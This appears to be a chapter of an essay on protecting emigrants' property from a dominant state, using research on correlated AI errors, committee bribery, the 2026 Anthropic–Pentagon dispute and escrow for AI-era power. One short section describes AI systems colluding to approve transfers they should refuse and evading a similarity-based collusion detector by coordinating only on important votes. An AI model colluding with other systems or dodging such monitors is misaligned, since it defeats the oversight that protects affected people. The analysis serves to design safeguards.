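Engineers asked whether human programmers could provide independent checks long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs' outputs differed. Stopping a train is usually safe, but a leaver's claim has no equally safe default, because stopping the payment may be what the dominant power wants.

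Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the method with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

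Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The paper's statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Some students, for example, forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. All the shared faults analysed by then involved programs from both universities, so separating the students had not been enough to prevent them.

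Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment had concluded only that, for one problem, several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, which does not make them useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that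 can contain three points. Programs in different languages, or from different companies' tools, often failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three voting together failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. In those 419 tests, at least two of the three programs failed together, so the vote could not correct them. Someone who leaves might expect similar results from three AI judges, who would probably catch one system's odd mistake but would still reject an unusual claim that confused all of them.

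### How many votes is a panel worth?

Judging a claim is more like reading a document and deciding what it implies than like writing geometry software. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one.

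If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, so a government that replaced human judges with a panel of AI systems could lose much of the panel's independence without reducing its size.

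Kohli's panel of nine models chose the right answer 72 percent of the time, no better than its best member, though people disagree on many of the items. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Someone who leaves should therefore still be able to appeal to a person after nine systems have rejected their claim.

More capable models seem to share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to questions that already had trusted solutions. The table gives their results for one set of 400 questions.

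| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Worth how many independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Buying leading models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent, since those errors were about as correlated as the errors of three Google models. Adding small models made the panel more independent but slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. On another set of questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage, this mixed panel was the most accurate. People who leave want both accuracy and independence, so a less capable judge with different weaknesses may be worth including if it can send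 doubtful cases to a human.

Errors that AI systems share can also shut a person out everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview at all, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms' choices had been independent. Shared errors may not explain the whole difference, because every firm was filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it. Still, an emigrant could be refused by every bank if the banks' models all mistook an old identity document for a forgery.

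Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models that had neither in common. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs as causes, but could not separate their effects. He reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. That figure probably overstates the problem, because even perfect forecasters would make the same errors on events that are impossible to predict.

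All these studies measure mistakes, and none tested whether the systems would obey an order to seize property. Systems might all obey the same minister, or all refuse, regardless of how many mistakes they share.

### Why separate systems may act alike

Several AI systems may approve the same seizure for different reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

| Reason | Example | What could help |
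|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Every system misreads the same foreign marriage certificate | Tests on cases with known answers, and appeal to a person |
| Shared values | Every system reads the certificate correctly but gives emigrants' claims less weight | A system that answers to the leavers |
| Shared suppliers | One company updates every system or owns the computers they run on | Separate developers, data centres and control of updates |
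| Collusion | The systems coordinate to approve a transfer that each should refuse | Limited contact, records of what they exchange, and outside inspection |

Shared values are the hardest to notice because the systems may pass every test of accuracy. If most people in the home country regard leavers as traitors, models trained on their writing could absorb that attitude. Consistent with this, Spiro found that his models' biases closely resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared, though he could compare only five subject areas.

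AI systems that share a supplier can all fail at once, which would make their checks on each other worthless. AgentCity has several agents repeat valuable work and compare results, but Ruan and Zhang note that this fails if all the agents use the same compromised model. Someone who leaves would need to know who trained each system and who owns the computers it runs on, as well as who is named in the contract.

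Collusion is hard to tell apart from similarity. AgentCity looks for agents that rank proposals suspiciously alike. Its planned test uses five agents with identical rankings, which are the easiest to catch. Agents that coordinated only on important votes might escape detection. Models with similar training may also rank proposals alike without contact, so the detector could flag honest systems. Limiting contact between systems makes collusion harder, but also makes it harder for them to warn one another that someone has tampered with an update.

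### A guarantee that nobody can change

Someone who expects to be away for forty years would want a promise that no later government can change. AI might come closer to providing one than constitutions have. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values for millions of years, with copies kept in many places in case of local accidents. But it also warns that such an institution could endanger humanity's future if it preserved badly chosen values.

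If the United States could have set up such a guarantee in 1830 for the property of anyone who left a state, it would have protected a departing planter's claim to the enslaved people left behind, and it would still be in force. It would also have preserved smaller mistakes, such as a clerk's entry naming the wrong sister as the owner of a house.

An institution determined to keep its values could also prevent its AI systems from encountering arguments that might change those values. In the extreme case that Finnveden and his co-authors describe, it would stop all reasoning that might change them, and so halt progress in philosophy. It would then be very unlikely to discover that the original guarantee was unjust.

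One compromise would let residents and leavers amend the guarantee together. Each side's AI systems would have a veto, and changes would take effect only after a delay long enough for owners to move what they could. Someone would still have to decide who represents the leavers. After sixty years, the owners might be grandchildren who have never seen the house. If the state chose their representative, it could pick someone who would agree to its changes.

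## Can a dominant power buy, replace or outgrow the veto players?

The calculations for custodians and AI systems used a fixed chance of capture for each, usually one in ten. A dominant power that badly wants the property can raise that chance by paying the people whose consent it needs or replacing them with more obliging people. It may also eventually become so strong that their refusal no longer matters.

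### Why a committee can cost less than one person

Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that bribing a committee can cost almost nothing, even though there are several people to bribe. He illustrates the scheme with a property developer who wants to buy a green from three neighbours, all of whom would rather keep it, but it also works on custodians.

Suppose a seizure needs the approval of two custodians out of three, and each of them would lose 10 if it went ahead, perhaps because their own property would become less safe. The dominant power promises each custodian 11 if their approval turns out to be decisive, and 0.1 if they approve and it makes no difference. One custodian's choice then looks like this:

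| What the other two do | Result of refusing | Result of approving |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0.1 |
| One approves | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| Both approve | −10 | 0.1 − 10 = −9.9 |

Each custodian does better by approving in every row, so all three approve. The seizure passes with one vote to spare, so no single approval is decisive and the power owes only 0.3. Together the custodians lose almost 30. One custodian in sole control would have refused any offer below 10.

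Promising one another to refuse doesn't protect the custodians, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. Dal Bó proves this for committees of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. A four-of-five rule therefore doesn't prevent this scheme, although it made seizure very unlikely when each custodian faced a separate risk of capture.

Under unanimity the dominant power needs every custodian's approval, so it has to pay all three 11 each, or 33 in total. In the earlier example, seizure was worth 100 to the power and honouring its promise was worth 50, so it can spend up to 50 on bribes. It could therefore afford to bribe three custodians, or four for 44. Five would cost 55, but they might settle for barely more than 10 each, which would lower the total to about 50. Six would cost more than 60 even at that rate, so the power could not profitably bribe them all.

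The scheme works only if the custodians believe the power would pay them, and leavers worry about this power because its promises are hard to believe. The power could deposit the money with someone the custodians trust, and it would get nearly all of it back. Dal Bó also assumes a single briber. If the leavers make offers too, capture is no longer free, though it can become free again if entering the contest costs a rival even a little.

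### Custodians who object to taking part

So far the custodians care only about whether the seizure happens. Suppose each custodian who approves it also loses something, such as a licence, some clients or a clear conscience, even if the seizure doesn't happen. The power can still promise a large payment for a decisive approval and never have to make it. But it has to compensate everyone who approves for their personal loss, whether or not their approval is decisive.

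If a custodian loses L when the seizure succeeds and g by approving it, the cheapest way to win a two-of-three vote costs slightly more than the smaller of

2(L + g) and 3g.

If the power buys exactly two custodians, both are decisive and need full compensation. If it buys all three, none is decisive, so it only has to cover their personal losses. The table gives the approximate price when L is 10.

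| Rule | Personal loss from approving | Lowest total bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3, and the briber sees every vote | 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 of 3, and the briber sees only the result | 0 | 20 |
| 2 of 3, and the briber sees every vote | 5 | 15 |
| 2 of 3, and the briber sees every vote | 20 | 60 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 30 |

A power that can spend 50 could not buy all three custodians if each would lose 17 by approving the seizure. A custodian who earns a profit of 2 a year from the job, and would lose that profit by approving, has 20 at stake at the earlier discount factor. Three such custodians would cost 6 a year, which is very expensive for guarding assets worth 100. An established bank may already earn 2 a year from other clients, but that income is at risk only if those clients would leave a bank that helped to rob an emigrant.

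The second row of the table is Dal Bó's argument for secret ballots. A briber who can't see how anyone voted can't reward decisive votes, and has to compensate two custodians in full. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is best when voters care mainly about the outcome, as in general elections, and that open voting suits legislators whose constituents will punish a bad vote. Custodians who produce a joint signature can often hide which of them took part. But then the leavers can't tell whom to blame either, so the custodians face less of the personal loss that might have kept them honest.

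Custodians can also use a contract to make themselves more expensive to bribe. Each lodges a deposit that goes to the others if it approves an improper transfer, so it loses at least that amount by approving one. Dal Bó thinks political parties may do something similar for legislators, as the English Whigs did when they punished members for voting against the party.

Another remedy is to let any one custodian demand a unanimous vote, which raises the price to 30, the same as under a permanent unanimity rule. But if all three must agree to switch to unanimity, the power can pay one of them about 10 to block the switch and then win the vote as before.

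### Divided knowledge and cheap officials

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, are more hopeful about regulators who are willing to sell favours. They show that splitting tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can be a commitment against capture, because each regulator has less discretion to abuse. The result depends on regulators asking only for deals that the regulated firm would accept whatever its circumstances.

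Dividing what officials know could protect leavers in a similar way. One office might confirm who owns an account without seeing the balance, while another sees the balance with only a code number. Neither office alone could sell the dominant power a list of rich emigrants. But the two could combine their files, and a ministry with access to both would already have the list.

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that checks on officials can also make those officials easier to bribe. In its model, a poor majority elects the president, and a rich elite can sometimes organise to bribe him. A president without checks takes as much tax revenue as he wants and gives the rest to the poor. He already has the policy he likes best, so any bribe that would change his mind costs the elite more than they would gain. Under checks and balances, the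 legislature stops him from taking anything, so even a small bribe is very attractive and the elite can pay him to redistribute less. The result is similar if the checks take the form of veto players.

Voters may therefore have a good reason to remove vetoes. They approved constitutions that strengthened the president in Venezuela in 1999 (72 percent), Ecuador in 2008 (64 percent) and Bolivia in 2009 (61 percent). Acemoglu and colleagues also used a survey of 18 Latin American countries. Where the elite seemed to have captured politics, low-income people were more likely to support a president who closed congress than they were in stronger democracies. The researchers say this broadly supports their theory, though people may back a popular president for many other reasons.

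An unpaid veto holder is thus a risk to leavers, because even a small bribe is more than the holder is paid. Rich leavers face a further danger that involves no bribery. If most people at home come to see the vetoes as a way to protect the rich, they may vote to abolish them.

### Threats instead of bribes

The briber in Dal Bó's model can only pay voters, but a dominant power can often take things from them too. Suppose it threatens to impose a loss of 11 on any custodian who refuses. Each would rather lose 10 through the seizure, so all of them approve, even under a unanimity rule, and the power pays nothing. Six custodians can resist bribery only if the power can't hurt them. In practice, at least one has to live, and keep its key, somewhere the power can't reach.

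The power may also be able to dismiss custodians who refuse. It never has to pay a custodian more than the cheapest way around them would cost, so if it can install obedient replacements for 5 each, it can get past all six for 30, however much the original custodians would have demanded.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to remove a limit that one of its suppliers had placed on it. The supplier held something like a veto over two uses of its product, though the dispute did not concern people who leave or their property.

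Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had supplied American defence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions and could not directly see how the department used its models.

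On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

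The government argued that a private company should not dictate how the military fights, and that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models after the company's public criticism. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the government on the grounds that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable, since commanders can't stop an operation to settle a contract dispute. It is also a good reason to choose another supplier, which everyone involved agrees the department may do.

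Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. It considered the wider ban a punishment for speaking out.

The government had issued two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, so two courts heard the case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the measures before her were illegal retaliation for speech, and that the government should have heard the company first. She noted that the government now accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

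On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority thought it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want judges to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict to protect one company's finances. People who leave can expect similar treatment if they sue during a war.

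At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin thought that distrust based mainly on a company's public criticism could not justify such sweeping penalties.

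Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote, on 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the September ruling stood.

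A penalty of this kind may matter most to the next supplier. A company that values its limits at 10 and its government contract at 5 will give up the contract. If refusing would also cost it 20 in business with other contractors, it will give up the limits. Anthropic held out even though it expected to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so not every veto holder responds to threats as a simple model predicts.

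Employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Some of them may have feared being targeted next, like the residents in Weingast's game. But filing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to sell to the government, and the department needed only one capable supplier that would accept its terms.

A veto holder may delay a dominant power even if the power can replace it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. If a ruler needed six months to replace a company that refused to help seize leavers' savings, the leavers could use that time to move what they can.

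### When the power no longer needs consent

A power may also grow until neither the veto players nor anyone else can punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem between countries in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. A rival that doubts this might start a war before the United States gains that power.

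They call one difficulty the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and a country that needs nobody's cooperation has little to fear from a bad reputation. In their model, a promise of restraint is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is still at least as large as the gain after power has shifted. Spending a fortune now doesn't prove good intentions, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to spend the money, wait and attack later.

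The same thing can happen to leavers. In the 100/50 example, a penalty of 60 is enough to deter seizure. If AI lets the dominant power make everything it used to buy from the leavers, honouring the promise becomes worth nothing to it. Seizure is still worth 100, so a penalty of 60 no longer deters it.

The type-shift problem is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and the prospect of dominance may change the old ones. Patell and Guest show that a rival will refrain from war only if

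p ≤ c / V,

where p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c is what a war now would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if it waited and the state turned on it.

People who leave can apply the same rule to their savings. Suppose moving assets worth 100 abroad would cost them 20, and they have to decide now. They should keep the assets where they are only if the chance of a later seizure is at most 20 percent. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that a hostile government takes over and seizes the assets, the total risk passes 20 percent in the twelfth year.

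### Holding the power's own assets abroad

One of Patell and Guest's remedies is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable that belongs to the powerful state. If the state breaks its promise, it forfeits what it deposited. Unlike a bad reputation, this is a material loss, and the state suffers it even if no one at home wants to punish their leaders.

If the state gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country where it has little control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them.

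The right amount is hard to set, because a sum large enough to deter a much stronger future state may be more than today's government will risk. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the amount as the economy grows, or using things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

An overwhelmingly strong state might also take the escrow back by force. Suppose the dominant power will keep its promise only if it faces an expected penalty of at least 50. An escrow of 60 deters it only if its chance of recovering the assets is no more than one in six. An escrow of 100 deters it even if that chance is one in two. But if the power no longer values the leavers' trade, the penalty must be 100, so an escrow of 100 deters it only if it has no chance of recovering the assets.

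Patell and Guest's partial answer is that if the host can destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack, the attacker has to strike the victim and the host at the same moment. This would work less well for leavers. An invasion is obvious, but a host might take months to learn that a central bank had stopped processing emigrants' transfers, and longer to agree that this was a breach. It would then have to destroy valuable equipment and anger a much stronger country to protect foreigners' savings. The host is in effect another veto player, which the dominant power can bribe or threaten.

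An automatic penalty would take the decision away from the host. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. Once a party formally complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Leavers would want the same default, where the penalty takes effect unless somebody shows that their money has arrived. False alarms would then be costly, and leavers might be tempted to raise one if they stood to receive the forfeited assets.

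All this is far from current policy. Patell and Guest call escrow speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to give up so much control today.

### Partial reassurance

Patell and Guest are more optimistic when nobody knows how dominant the state will become. A rival may doubt that AI can deliver overwhelming power, that the United States will be the country to get it, or that it would use that power to destroy others. Measures that make such aggression less likely can therefore keep the peace even if aggression remains possible. In an invented example, the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, so it faces a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent. If it would go to war only at a risk above 10 percent, measures that reduce the last probability from 50 to 30 percent would prevent war by lowering the total risk to 7.5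 percent.

The restraint also does not need to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. Several weak measures may therefore be enough together, such as open diplomacy, stricter congressional control over the use of force, and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty.

Leavers can reason the same way about their property, since a modest reduction in risk may be worth having. But they are unlikely ever to catch up with the dominant power, so they need protection for as long as their property stays within its reach. They also have less to bargain with. The United States would be bargaining for protection from a possible war, whereas leavers can only threaten to hide their property, move it early or stop trading.

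### When a veto survives a change in relative power

This example again has six custodians who live beyond the power's reach. All six must approve a seizure, and each would lose 10 if it went ahead. The table shows how changes in the power's position affect them.

| Change | Most the power would spend | Cost of getting past all six | Does the veto hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Just over 60 | Yes |
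| The power no longer needs the leavers' trade | 100 | Just over 60 | No |
| It can replace each custodian for 5 | 50 | 30 | No |
| It can threaten all six | 50 | Almost 0 | No |
| It no longer needs the trade, but each custodian would also lose 10 by approving | 100 | Just over 120 | Yes |

The veto has to be physical as well as legal, so that the property can't move until the custodians act. Anthropic's terms did not give the company a physical veto, because the department could run the models without its help. A key that only the custodian holds does provide one, as long as nobody can break the cryptography or change the software that checks signatures.

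At least one custodian must also stay out of the dominant power's reach, even as that power grows. In practice, this usually requires another strong state to protect the custodian. That state can threaten the custodians too, so leavers face the strong-state dilemma again. They are safer while the two states are rivals, as Prussia and Salzburg were, but a deal between the states would put them in danger.

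What a dominant power would lose by seizing leavers' property has to grow as the power does. A fixed deposit or fine deters less as the power gets richer, unless somebody keeps adding to it. The custodians' own reasons for refusing to cooperate also have to last, and leavers need enough time to move their assets if those reasons weaken.

Growth may also make some property less tempting to seize. A state that AI has made a hundred times richer may not bother to take an emigrant's savings, and might even protect them for the sake of its reputation, since that would cost it little. But land, water and energy may remain scarce however rich the state becomes, and farmland and rivers can't be moved abroad. A community that has left with either therefore depends far more on its vetoes lasting than a family with money in the bank does.
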